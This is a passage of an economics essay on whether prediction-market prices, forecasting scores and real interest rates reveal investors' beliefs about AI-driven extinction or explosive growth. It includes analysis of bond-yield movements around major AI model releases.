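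Early payment also weakens the second distortion, because the winner gets the money before AI has had time to make everyone rich. Some distortion remains because people who expect to be ten times richer in five years have good reason to borrow and spend at once, which lowers the value of an extra dollar on the day the news breaks.

### Traders who expect doom

Low prices may also reflect who is willing to trade. Suppose one group of traders puts the chance of AI by the deadline at 20% and sees no danger in it. Another group puts the chance at 80% and expects doom in 90% of those cases. The contract pays only at the deadline.

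The second group expects that, of 100 possible futures, 20 have no AI, 8 have AI and survivors, and 72 end in doom. To this group, a Yes contract is worth 8 cents and a No contract 20 cents. If the first group sets the price of Yes at 20 cents, then No costs 80 cents, and both contracts cost far more than the second group thinks they are worth. These traders do better to spend their money now. The market settles at 20%, and the price does not reflect that half of the potential traders think AI is coming.

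The result changes only a little if the second group has money it would save anyway. A dollar kept until the deadline is worth 28 cents to them, because they expect to be around to use it in only 28 futures out of 100. The same dollar buys five Yes contracts, which are worth 40 cents to them. So they will buy Yes until its price reaches 8/28, or about 29%. Above that price, they would do better to buy No. People who are 80% sure that AI is coming would then be betting against it, and they would look like sceptics from their trades.

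Early payment matters a lot to this group. If the contract pays when AI arrives and leaves time to spend the money, Yes is worth 80 cents to them, and they should buy it at any lower price. A low price on such a contract suggests that people with these views are few, have little money to bet or don't think betting is worth the trouble. Expecting to die before they collect can't explain the low price.

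### Real-money contracts on AGI

The longest-running real-money contract on AGI comes from Kalshi, an American exchange for event contracts. CFTC's *Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?* (2024), an entry in the US derivatives regulator's product list, records it as a binary option certified in January 2024. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on a cryptocurrency service that resells the contract, reproduces the rules. The contract pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has achieved AGI, and OpenAI itself is the source for the outcome.

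Around April 2026, the prices on that page were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% for one before 2028 and 44% for one before 2030. These prices imply that if OpenAI hasn't made the announcement by the start of 2027, it has about a 13% chance of doing so that year, and about the same chance in each of the following two years if it still hasn't. If that rate continued, the total chance of an announcement would pass 50% in the autumn of 2030.

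The next table uses the first formula to convert these prices into unconditional probabilities. The conversion assumes the worst case, in which doom always arrives before the winner can use the money.

| Deadline | Price of Yes | Implied a if d = 10% | Implied a if d = 40% | Implied a if d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 16.4% | 22.7% | 63.8% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 28.1% | 36.9% | 77.8% |
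| Before 2030 | 44% | 46.6% | 56.7% | 88.7% |

If d were 40%, an announcement before 2030 would already be more likely than not. Adding the full second distortion, with consumption ten times higher, would raise the 44% to 93%.

But the settlement rules make corrections of this size implausible. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE*, the terms for a similar contract on whether an AI company will release a given model, treats the deadline as the latest possible expiry date. If the model comes out sooner, the contract expires early and the exchange pays the winner $1 by the next day, unless it reviews the outcome. At least one other Kalshi contract uses the same wording. If the AGI contract does too, as seems likely, a winner would have the money within days of OpenAI's announcement. Doom would have to come almost at once to make the bet worthless, which would put g close to zero. The second distortion should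 also be small, because the economy would change little in those few days. The 44% is then close to the probability traders actually assign to an announcement, apart from the usual trading costs and the interest they lose by tying up money until 2030.

One version of the survival problem remains, and it works in the opposite direction. Suppose that OpenAI announces AGI in 40 futures out of 100, and the winners collect in time. In another 20, a laboratory builds an unannounced AI that kills everyone before the deadline. In the last 40, neither happens. No is worthless in the 20 futures where nobody survives to collect, so the price of Yes is 40/80, or 50%. This overstates the 40% chance of an announcement but understates the 60% chance of powerful AI. Secret development is therefore a bigger problem for reading this contract than a catastrophe that follows an announcement.

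A more ordinary problem is that an announcement isn't the same as transformative AI. OpenAI could declare success early for publicity or stay silent for legal or political reasons, or a competitor could get there first. People inside the company may also know its plans. When The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* looked at these markets, companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. So a jump in the price might reflect a leaked press release rather than a change in anyone's view of the technology.

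Some of these prices also come from markets with little money in them. Polymarket, Kalshi's main competitor, offers a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2026. By June 2026, 504 traders had made 3,371 trades in it worth $78,000, or about $23 a trade, according to Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*. Trading in a Polymarket contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of that month was about forty times as large. People now trade billions of dollars a month on prediction markets, but sport makes up 81% of Kalshi's volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. In a market as small as the AGI one, a single enthusiast could move the price by more than a 10% risk of doom would, and a professional investor who thought the price was wrong could earn very little by correcting it. Kalshi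 may start asking traders about their positions in its model-release contracts when those positions reach $25,000.

### Forecasts that pay in points

Around the end of 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, thought AGI was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after, according to The Information, while prices on the real-money markets Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. An even chance over ten years is about 7% a year if the yearly chance is constant. It probably isn't constant, but the comparison is still informative, because both distortions should make the real-money figure lower than the play-money one. Play money can't buy anything, so its value doesn't fall much when people get rich. Yet the real-money figure was about twice as high. The most likely reason is that the questions were different, since a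 company can announce AGI well before most people would agree that it exists.

Metaculus, a platform that combines its members' forecasts, scores members on accuracy but doesn't pay them for it. The choice of question matters there too. Andrews and Farboodi use the site's forecasts to sort AI model releases into good and bad news about progress. They found that some releases moved the median date for one definition of AGI later while appearing to raise the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040.

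A forecaster who cares only about their score has the same reason as a trader to ignore futures that end in doom. Under a common scoring rule, someone who reports a probability p gets ln(p) points if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Both numbers are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. If nobody is left to keep score after doom, the expected score is:

a(1 − d) × ln(p) + (1 − a) × ln(1 − p)

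Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best report, p = a(1 − d) / (1 − ad), which is q again. A forecaster who believes a is 50% and d is 40% would maximize their score by reporting 37.5%. As with a contract, the problem disappears if the platform awards the points when AI arrives and doom comes only afterward.

However, the incentive to shade the forecast is weak. In this example, honestly reporting 50% instead of 37.5% worsens the expected score by only about 5%, from −0.529 to −0.555, and loses the forecaster no money. Many forecasters have probably never thought about the issue, and those who have may prefer to tell the public what they believe. Unpaid forecasts are therefore likely to be closer to the unconditional probability than the price of a contract that pays only at the deadline. But the weak incentive also gives forecasters less reason to be careful than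 traders, who lose money to better-informed traders when they are careless.

An essay prize avoids the survival problem because the judges can pay for a forecast long before the date it concerns, so neither they nor the forecaster has to survive until then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, while the contest judges' views ranged from about 10% to 45%. But the judges had to reward the quality of the argument, since nobody could yet check the answer.

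## Whether interest rates reveal the probability of extinction

The probability of survival, s, cancels when an investor compares two assets that pay on the same date, but not when the investor chooses between buying an asset and spending the money today. People have little reason to save if they expect to be dead in ten years, or if they expect to be rich. If enough people think this way, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate to attract lenders. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish built their argument on this effect, and it is the best reason to look for a forecast of extinction in market prices.

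### Saving less because of death or riches

The saving condition from Chow and colleagues, introduced earlier, balances the benefit of spending one more unit today against that of lending it out and spending the proceeds later, if the lender survives. When growth is certain, it reduces approximately to the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption, and ρ combines impatience with the yearly risk of extinction. The last term, σ, measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary from year to year. When σ is low, people who expect to be richer later have a strong desire to spend some of that wealth now, so growth has a large effect on interest rates. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a σ of 1.

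Chow and colleagues set σ to 1 and ρ to 1%. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, about what had been normal in rich countries, while growth of 30% a year gives 31%. They chose 30% because some forecasters use it as the threshold for "explosive" growth. Economists usually put σ somewhere between 0.2 and 2, so with 30% growth the growth term alone could be anything from 15% to 150%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so a 2% yearly risk would raise it from 1% to about 3%, and the interest rate from 2% to about 4%.

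In the data behind their original essay, Chow and colleagues found no real interest rate above 5%. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%. They took this as strong evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI within ten years, and as weaker evidence that they did not expect it within 30 to 50 years.

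Chow and colleagues find that the risk of extinction raises interest rates in many versions of their model, provided that somebody in the market anticipates it. The result holds when people can't insure their incomes, when each generation saves for its own old age, and when people care about more than the level of their consumption.

Expected growth affects interest rates less reliably. If people care only about how much they consume relative to their neighbours, a boom that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if new products keep extra money as useful to people as it was before they got richer, a possibility that Chow and colleagues take from the economist Philip Trammell. The Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objected to treating economic growth as one thing. If these objections were entirely right,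 expected growth would not affect interest rates, and rates would be a better guide to extinction.

For simplicity, Chow and colleagues also assume that the amount available to consume each year is fixed, which matters more in the case of extinction. If everyone wants to spend more today but there is nothing more to buy, interest rates have to rise until people no longer want to spend more. In practice, an economy can produce more restaurant meals and fewer factories. People would then be poorer if the world survived, so an extra dollar would be worth more to them, which offsets part of the rise in interest rates. The numbers below exclude this effect, so they overstate how strongly rates would react.

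### Evidence from growth forecasts

The essay compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Faster growth tended to follow higher yields. On the fitted line, the American ten-year yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponded to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, far below an AI-driven growth explosion. But yields and growth had both drifted downwards for decades, and the critic who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the many observations might amount to little more than two downward trends.

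Chow and colleagues partly addressed this in the 2023 version of their paper by testing whether interest rates change when growth forecasts do, using surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. They made twelve comparisons, which differed in the type of bond, the measure of growth and the length of time. Each one-percentage-point rise in expected growth was associated with a rise of 0.2 to 1 point in the real interest rate, with an average of 0.53. Eleven of the twelve estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level.

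At that average, raising growth from 1% to 30% would add about 15 points to interest rates. That is half of what the Ramsey rule gives with σ at 1, but still far outside anything on record. It is also a large extrapolation, because Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which forecasts of GDP growth moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys. Keeping them didn't change the direction of the results. Forecasts of growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in interest rates. Other factors cause most of the year-to-year movement in real rates, and the effect of a modest fear of extinction would have to be distinguished from theirs.

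The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. The forum critic suggested that a wave of good investment opportunities could raise interest rates, because firms borrow more, and then raise growth once the investments pay off, even if savers foresaw none of it. The 2023 paper described a planned test that used news about patents as a source of changes in expected growth, but gave no results.

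Chow and colleagues updated the paper in June 2026 under the title *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it shows that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and realized growth across countries. Several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but they used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. The length of the loan matters because central banks control short-term rates. When they raise rates to fight inflation, growth slows for a while, which hides any long-run tendency for rates and growth to rise together.

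### Evidence from people who expect to die

Chow and colleagues searched for studies of how the risk of human extinction affects interest rates and found essentially none, so they turned to research on people who learn something about their own life expectancy.

Two of the studies come from Malawi. In one, a new AIDS therapy became available in some areas before others, and people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In the other, an experiment, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock. In an American survey, people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, after the researchers allowed for income, cognitive ability and attitudes to risk.

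Other studies concern education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, each extra year of life expectancy raised years of schooling by 3%.

The education results are weak evidence about interest rates. Someone with a short life expectancy might skip college and still save, because their children can inherit savings but not a degree. Extinction, however, would also kill the children, so it removes a reason to save that an ordinary fatal illness leaves in place. The studies of individual saving may therefore understate how strongly people would react to the prospect of extinction.

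The Cold War looks like a better test, because nuclear war threatened whole families at once. Several studies compared saving with fear of nuclear war, but Chow and colleagues describe them inconsistently. Their essay mentions a few papers in which people who feared war saved less, while their 2023 paper describes mostly positive correlations between fear and saving in the United States and a negative one across 19 rich countries. Fear could plausibly raise saving as well as lower it, because most people would survive many kinds of nuclear war and would badly need whatever savings they could still reach.

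### Why a yield cannot isolate doom

Even if people react to extinction risk exactly as the theory predicts, a yield mixes that reaction with several others. In the earlier bond example, a ten-year yield of 2.26% fitted both an s of 0.8 with no growth and certain survival with 25% more consumption. For a bond that pays after h years, Andrews and Farboodi write the yield in a form that separates the ingredients:

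1 + yield = (1/β) × s^(−1/h) × E[u′(C then) / u′(C now) | S]^(−1/h)

The first factor is impatience, the second is survival, and the third reflects how much richer survivors expect to be. In the third, u′(C) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption. One observed number can't determine all three factors. And because s falls when either doom or post-scarcity becomes more likely, a rise in yields caused entirely by lower s could be terrible or wonderful news.

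Recent yields show how much the answer depends on the other two factors. The American 30-year real rate was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin called it the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. The table gives the chance of doom or post-scarcity within 30 years that would produce this rate, assuming logarithmic utility and ignoring uncertainty about growth.

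| Yearly impatience | Yearly growth of consumption if people survive | Implied chance of doom or post-scarcity within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 56% |
| 0% | 1% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 1% | 2% | None (the rate is already too low) |

Nobody knows average impatience to within a percentage point, so a reader can get nearly any answer by choosing a plausible row. But if people are at least slightly impatient and expect consumption to grow, and nothing else pushes yields down, the yield still implies that the chance of extinction is below 56%.

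Uncertainty about growth pushes yields down, because people who don't know whether they will be rich or poor save in case they turn out to be poor. Chow and colleagues include a term for this in their version of the Ramsey rule. The effect increases with the bond's maturity if the uncertainty is about the average growth rate over many years. Andrews and Farboodi derive a formula for this case, which subtracts from the yield half the product of the variance of average growth, the number of years and the square of relative risk aversion. If investors' uncertainty about average growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the 30-year yield falls by 0.6 points with a risk aversion of 1, and by 2.4 points with a risk aversion of 2.

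A fall of 2.4 percentage points from other causes would offset the rise in yield from a 50% chance of extinction. The next table shows how much a given chance of extinction or post-scarcity adds to a yield that would otherwise be zero.

| Chance before the bond pays | Added to the ten-year yield | Added to the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
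| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 25.9 points | 8.0 points |

These effects are much smaller than the jump from 2% to 31% in the Ramsey example because explosive growth was certain in that example. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of 30% growth a year for the next decade and an 80% chance of no growth. With σ at 1, this adds about 2.1 points to the ten-year yield. Putting the average growth rate of 6% a year into the Ramsey rule would overstate the increase as 6 points. The bond keeps its full value in the 80% of futures without growth, so the chance of explosive growth can lower its price by at most 20%.

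A low yield is therefore good evidence that investors do not widely believe transformative AI is nearly certain within ten years. If they saw an even chance of extinction within a decade, the ten-year yield should be about seven percentage points higher, and it is hard to see what could hide a rise that large. A low yield is much weaker evidence that investors reject the kind of estimate worried researchers often give. If every investor agreed with Evan Hubinger that extinction within a decade has a 10% probability, the ten-year yield would rise by about one point.

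Halperin makes a similar distinction for growth. He thinks growth above 10% would certainly raise interest rates a lot, but that even 5% growth would be hard to infer from rates, although it would be faster than the American boom of the late 1990s.

### Whether anyone would move the rate

So far we have assumed that everyone in the market has the same beliefs and acts on them. In most markets, a few well-informed traders are enough to correct a price, because they make money by doing so. The critic on the forum argued that nobody can make money by trading on a belief that transformative AI is imminent.

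The critic imagined a machine that pays its owner $100 one day after transformative AI arrives, when the owner will be either dead or too rich for the money to matter. The machine is worthless to its last owner, so nobody should buy it at any earlier time unless they hope to resell it to someone more foolish. A bet that interest rates will rise has the same problem, because it pays off only if other people come to expect AI soon enough for the winner to enjoy the money.

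If traders won't correct the interest rate, it can change only when ordinary savers decide to spend more. The critic guessed that tens of millions of people would have to do so, because even billionaires can't consume enough to move the rate when the world has at least $500 trillion of assets. On this view, interest rates reflect the beliefs of the American and European upper middle class more than those of the best-informed investors.

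The individual saver doesn't have much reason to react, either. Someone with $4 million to spend over 40 years, logarithmic utility, no impatience and an interest rate of zero would do best to spend $100,000 a year if there were no danger. If there is a 20% chance that everyone dies at the end of year ten, the best plan is to spend about $118,000 a year for ten years and $94,000 a year after that. Switching to this plan is worth only as much as a 0.5% increase in spending every year. If the chance is 50%, the best plan is to spend $160,000 a year for ten years and $80,000 a year after that, and switching is worth about as much as a 5.6% increase.

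Many people would not rearrange their finances for half a percent, especially if the new plan left them poorer for 30 years in the likely event that the world survived. If believers hold 5% of all wealth and all follow the plan for a 20% risk, total spending rises by less than 1%. The table above gives yields for the case where everyone believes in the danger and responds in full.

One answer to the critic is that someone who expects extinction can gain without waiting for anyone else to agree, by borrowing at today's rate and spending the money. Someone who could borrow $100,000 for 30 years at a real rate of 2.75% would owe about $226,000 in today's money at the end, but would repay nothing if extinction came first. Chow and colleagues suggested in their essay that philanthropists borrow to pay for work on AI safety. But lenders want collateral, which limits how much anyone can borrow this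 way.

Traders can also profit before the end without the whole world agreeing with them. If the 30-year real yield rose from 2.75% to 3.75%, the price of a bond with a single payment in 30 years would fall by about a quarter. A trader who had borrowed and sold such bonds could buy them back at the lower price and keep the difference. If AI advances in visible steps over several years, it isn't absurd to expect a one-point rise with time left to spend the profit. The critic granted that such a bet could work, but called it a bet on public opinion. Traders often bet on public opinion in other markets too, but there a trader who is right about the facts can usually wait for everyone else to agree.

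The commenter who pointed out that investors do buy AI shares also explained why they would expect to keep them. The commenter argued that a coalition of governments could build AGI sooner and more safely if private investors supplied computing power and talent, so it would have good reason to promise them a return and deliver it. The commenter knew many investors who expected such AI soon. They preferred AI shares to bets on interest rates because the returns were better, though they also liked cheap 30-year mortgages. But they were far too few to set the share prices of chip companies, let alone the price of government bonds. On this account, interest rates are low mainly because most of the money belongs to people who don't expect AI to transform the world soon. That supports Chow and colleagues' conclusion about market beliefs, although the commenter considered interest rates a slower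 and poorer indicator than AI shares.

Another answer to the critic's objection applies to expectations of growth but not of extinction. Companies that expect AI to be profitable borrow to build data centres, which raises interest rates even if no saver has thought about the future. In the March interview, Halperin mentioned a bond issue of roughly $27 billion by Meta and thought that such borrowing was probably pushing up rates already. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, agreed that investment in data centres was pushing rates up, but found that weaker investment in housing was offsetting it for now. Expecting extinction gives companies no reason to build data centres, so it can affect rates only through people who decide to save less or borrow more for themselves. The critic's objection is therefore strongest for extinction, the case where interest rates would be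 most useful.

### Models in which AI lowers safe rates

The argument also assumes that the people who buy safe bonds will share in the wealth. The economist Caleb Maresca drops this assumption in a 2026 model. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%.

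In this model, AI replaces most human labour, and many workers own no shares. These workers expect their wages to lose value, so they save as much as they can in the safe asset, the only one available to them. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca's description of this as "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". The owners of AI companies become very rich, but they don't set the price of safe bonds.

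This could hide a risk of extinction. Suppose, for example, that savers see a 50% chance that AI cuts their consumption by a third within ten years, and otherwise expect no change. Under logarithmic utility, M is 1.5 if AI arrives and 1 if it doesn't. A ten-year bond that promises 1 then costs 1.25 and yields about −2.2% a year. Now add an independent 20% chance of doom. The bond's price falls to 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.00 and its yield rises to zero, the same as if savers had never heard of AI, so an observer could not infer either fear from the yield.

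In their original essay, Chow and colleagues gave two reasons not to overstate the importance of inequality. First, under their wealth-weighted rule for asset prices, a small elite that expects to become extremely rich will dominate the market, and its members will want to spend some of their future wealth now. Second, they doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The first reason depends on the elite being willing to borrow, but in the models that produce low interest rates, the people who get rich either stay out of the safe bond market or save most of what they gain.

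Andrews and Farboodi describe a model of the second kind by the economist Ricardo Caballero. In the model, an AI boom enriches households that already save a large share of their wealth. Their extra saving lowers interest rates, which helps support high share prices and more investment in AI. People can expect to consume more, so falling yields don't have to be bad news for anyone.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer an explanation based on the risk that the government won't repay Treasury bonds in full, rather than on saving. If AI speeds up growth, tax revenue rises, the debt becomes easier to repay and investors accept a lower yield. This kind of fall in yields comes from the payoff Y, not from M, and could happen while s was also falling. Andrews and Farboodi also mention work by Andrew Chen that treats AI as a possible ordinary disaster, the kind that makes safe bonds more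 valuable.

Firms might also respond to AI by delaying investments they can't undo if, for example, they expect much better machines in two years. That would lower the demand for loans. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarizes a model in which people save heavily because they are unsure whether a boom will come. Even so, interest rates rise moderately. The model includes only the good outcomes of AI, so it can't show how fear of extinction would affect rates.

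A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached the opposite result. In its model, AI takes over work, and each household's share of the artificial workforce depends on its wealth when AI arrives, so households compete to accumulate wealth before then. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16% in the main scenarios, compared with about 3% without this competition.

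A rush to accumulate wealth would raise interest rates in this case, even though saving normally lowers them. Capital now brings both its ordinary earnings and a claim on the future workforce, and investors accept lower earnings from a factory or a data centre to get that claim. A plain loan doesn't provide it, so lenders demand a much higher interest rate to compensate. This effect can occur without any risk of extinction or any growth before AI arrives, but someone who applied the Ramsey rule to a 10% rate would wrongly attribute the rate to one of these causes.

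Maresca sees no contradiction between the two papers and says, as quoted by Blockworks, that they "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". But a range from zero to 16% is far wider than the effect of any extinction risk that most experts take seriously. One would have to know which model is right, or how far each applies, to infer s from a yield.

American central bankers also disagree about how AI will affect real interest rates. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) contrasts two views within the Federal Reserve, neither of which involves extinction. Michael Barr, a governor, expects AI to raise real rates because firms will want more capital and households that expect higher wages will save less. Kevin Warsh, the chair, argues that AI will hold down costs and inflation, which in effect implies lower real rates for some time.

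Many estimates of the American natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch could not explain most of the rise with news about government deficits, AI or monetary policy, and yields fell around AI news. A one-point rise in the annual rate, if it lasted for 30 years and came entirely from a lower s, would correspond to about a 26% chance of doom or post-scarcity over that period. There is no particular reason to believe that a lower s caused the rise, but specialists still cannot explain movements in interest rates as large as those a serious fear of extinction would produce.

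## Bond yields around AI model releases

A single bond yield can't show what investors think about extinction, because many combinations of impatience, growth and survival could produce it. Changes in yields around AI news are easier to interpret, because a model release doesn't make people more patient. Andrews and Farboodi measure how yields on US government bonds move around these releases. Long-term yields should rise if a release makes explosive growth or doom seem more likely, but they fell.

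### The releases and the statistical tests

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. On each date Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these companies because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

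They measure the change in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, and repeat this with 15 days on either side. The windows start before the release because information leaks. For example, METR, an organization that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

The windows overlap, especially in 2025, which had 16 of the 30 dates. An average trading day that year fell inside three or four of the longer windows. Andrews and Farboodi deal with this by estimating the average change in yields on each day relative to a release (ten days before, nine days before and so on) and adding up the daily changes. The method, which they call an imperfect solution, works if every release has the same effect and the effects of neighbouring releases add together.

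Yields move for many reasons, so they can also fall sharply around random dates. The permutation test measures how often that happens. It keeps the actual yields but replaces the release dates with random trading days, the same number in each calendar year, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. The resulting p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the observed one if releases had no effect on yields.

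This test assumes that companies were equally likely to release their models on any day of the same year. That would be wrong if, for example, they rush to respond to each other's releases. The time-shift test avoids this assumption by keeping the pattern of release dates and shifting the yield series forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. It requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 and is less likely to detect a real effect.

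### How far yields fell

On average, bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a model's release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain the early start, but this timing also makes it harder to be sure that the model caused the fall.

Andrews and Farboodi separate good news about AI progress from bad by using the median date Metaculus forecasters give for the arrival of general AI. The date moved closer around 17 releases ("faster") and further away around 13 ("slower"). The table gives p-values for the ten-year Treasury bond alone and for all the Treasury and TIPS maturities together. The combined p-values include a correction, because someone who tests a dozen bonds is likely to find a large fall in one of them by chance.

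| Releases and test | Ten-year Treasury, 15 days either side | Ten-year Treasury, 30 days either side | All bonds, corrected, 15 days | All bonds, corrected, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, permutation | below 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30, time-shift | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster, permutation | below 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 faster, time-shift | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
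| 13 slower, permutation | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 slower, time-shift | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence across all 30 releases is moderate. After correction, it is significant at the usual 5% level only in the permutation test with the shorter window. With no reason to prefer either window, one should double the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078. The same calculation for the faster releases gives 0.014, which is fairly strong evidence.

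A clear result in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. To check whether they do, Andrews and Farboodi rank the releases by the change in yields and again by the change in the Metaculus date, then compare the rankings. With the shorter window, the correlation for ten-year TIPS is 0.61, so yields tended to fall more around releases where forecasters brought their date forward more. The corrected p-value for all bonds is 0.003. With the longer window, the correlation drops to 0.22 and the corrected p-value is 0.441.

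The results don't depend on any single date, including 14 March 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released models four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out certain sets of two or three dates removes the statistical significance, though yields still fall around the remaining faster releases. At long maturities, the falls around faster releases also persist after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

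Yields didn't rise around the slower releases, which is puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On average, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and by 0.5 points around the slower ones. But that probability has been above 95% since autumn 2023, so nearly all the comparison comes from the earliest releases.

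The average across all 30 releases is also puzzling. Investors who price bonds correctly should be surprised in each direction about equally often. If the falls in yields are real, model releases surprised bond investors in the same direction for three years.

### Shorter windows

Christensen and Rudebusch warn that unrelated economic news may affect interest rates over a window as long as 61 trading days, and that controls may not remove all of this effect. They use three-day windows around 26 release dates up to September 2025. They also change the release date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024, the date in Google's records.

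The ten-year Treasury yield also fell in these windows, by 0.0132 percentage points a day over 75 days, or about one percentage point in total, although this is significant only at the 10% level. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, report a fall of 0.066 percentage points over three days and 0.090 over fifteen, across 17 releases. Most of the reaction therefore seems to come quickly, which makes contamination a less likely explanation for the whole result.

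Markets can also react slowly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Commentators blamed the release for a fall in Nvidia's share price a week later, which a three-day window would have missed.

Christensen and Rudebusch also estimate how much of the fall reflects lower expected interest rates. The rest is a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for locking up their money, or a smaller premium for bonds that are hard to sell. In their four models, the expected real short-term rate five to ten years ahead fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in total, and the corresponding market rate fell by about 0.63. A lower yearly risk of doom should mainly reduce expected short-term rates, because lenders would need less compensation for that risk in every future year. A lower risk would therefore explain about half of the fall more naturally than all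 of it.

### Whether survival beliefs alone could explain the falls

Yields fall if investors become more confident that they will survive to collect. Andrews and Farboodi test whether this alone could explain their results, using the fact that s cancels from the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date.

Take an inflation-linked bond and an ordinary Treasury bond that each make a single payment in h years. The inflation-linked bond pays one unit of consumption. The Treasury bond pays one dollar, which buys 1/P units, where P is the price level at that date relative to today's. The earlier formula for relative prices then gives:

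price of Treasury / price of TIPS = E[M/P | S] / E[M | S]

Anyone can calculate the left side from the two yields:

price of Treasury / price of TIPS = ((1 + Treasury yield) / (1 + TIPS yield))^(−h)

If only s changed around the releases, this ratio should have stayed the same. Andrews and Farboodi replaced the yield with the ratio in their regression, for maturities of 2 to 20 years and the longer window. The ratio barely changed at short maturities but rose at long ones, and they "strongly reject" survival beliefs as the only cause.

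"Strongly" overstates the result. They describe the rise as marginally significant, their term for p-values below 10%, at maturities of nine years and longer, although the significance grows with maturity. The significance thresholds apply to each maturity separately, without the correction they use for yields. The test also uses the longer window, in which the falls in yields across all 30 releases are not significant after correction.

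A clearer rejection would still be weak evidence about survival. The right side of the ratio is the purchasing power that investors expect a dollar to have if they survive, with more weight on states where money is scarce. The ratio therefore mostly measures expected inflation. The next table shows how the ratio responds to different news, assuming that investors are certain about inflation and begin with a 90% chance of surviving ten years.

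| News | Ten-year Treasury yield | Ten-year TIPS yield | Treasury price divided by TIPS price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25% | 2.00% | 0.804 |
| Chance of survival rises to 90.9% | 4.15% | 1.90% | 0.804 |
| Expected growth falls by 0.1 points a year (logarithmic utility) | 4.15% | 1.90% | 0.804 |
| Chance of survival rises to 90.9% and expected inflation falls by 0.05 points a year | 4.10% | 1.90% | 0.808 |

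In the last row the ratio rises, so the test correctly rejects a change in beliefs about survival as the only cause. But that change accounts for the whole fall in the real interest rate, and inflation accounts only for the extra fall in the Treasury yield. A change in the ratio therefore doesn't show that beliefs about survival stayed the same. It also doesn't favour growth as the explanation, since news about growth needn't move the ratio either.

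Andrews and Farboodi note that the rise in the ratio suggests lower expected inflation over long horizons. The link to falling yields looks weaker still in their results for separate groups of releases. The gap between Treasury and TIPS yields, which measures expected inflation, narrowed at all maturities around the slower releases, when yields themselves hardly changed. Around the faster releases, it narrowed only at longer maturities, and the change was marginally significant only at the longest. Much of the movement in the ratio may come from releases that don't account for the falls in yields.

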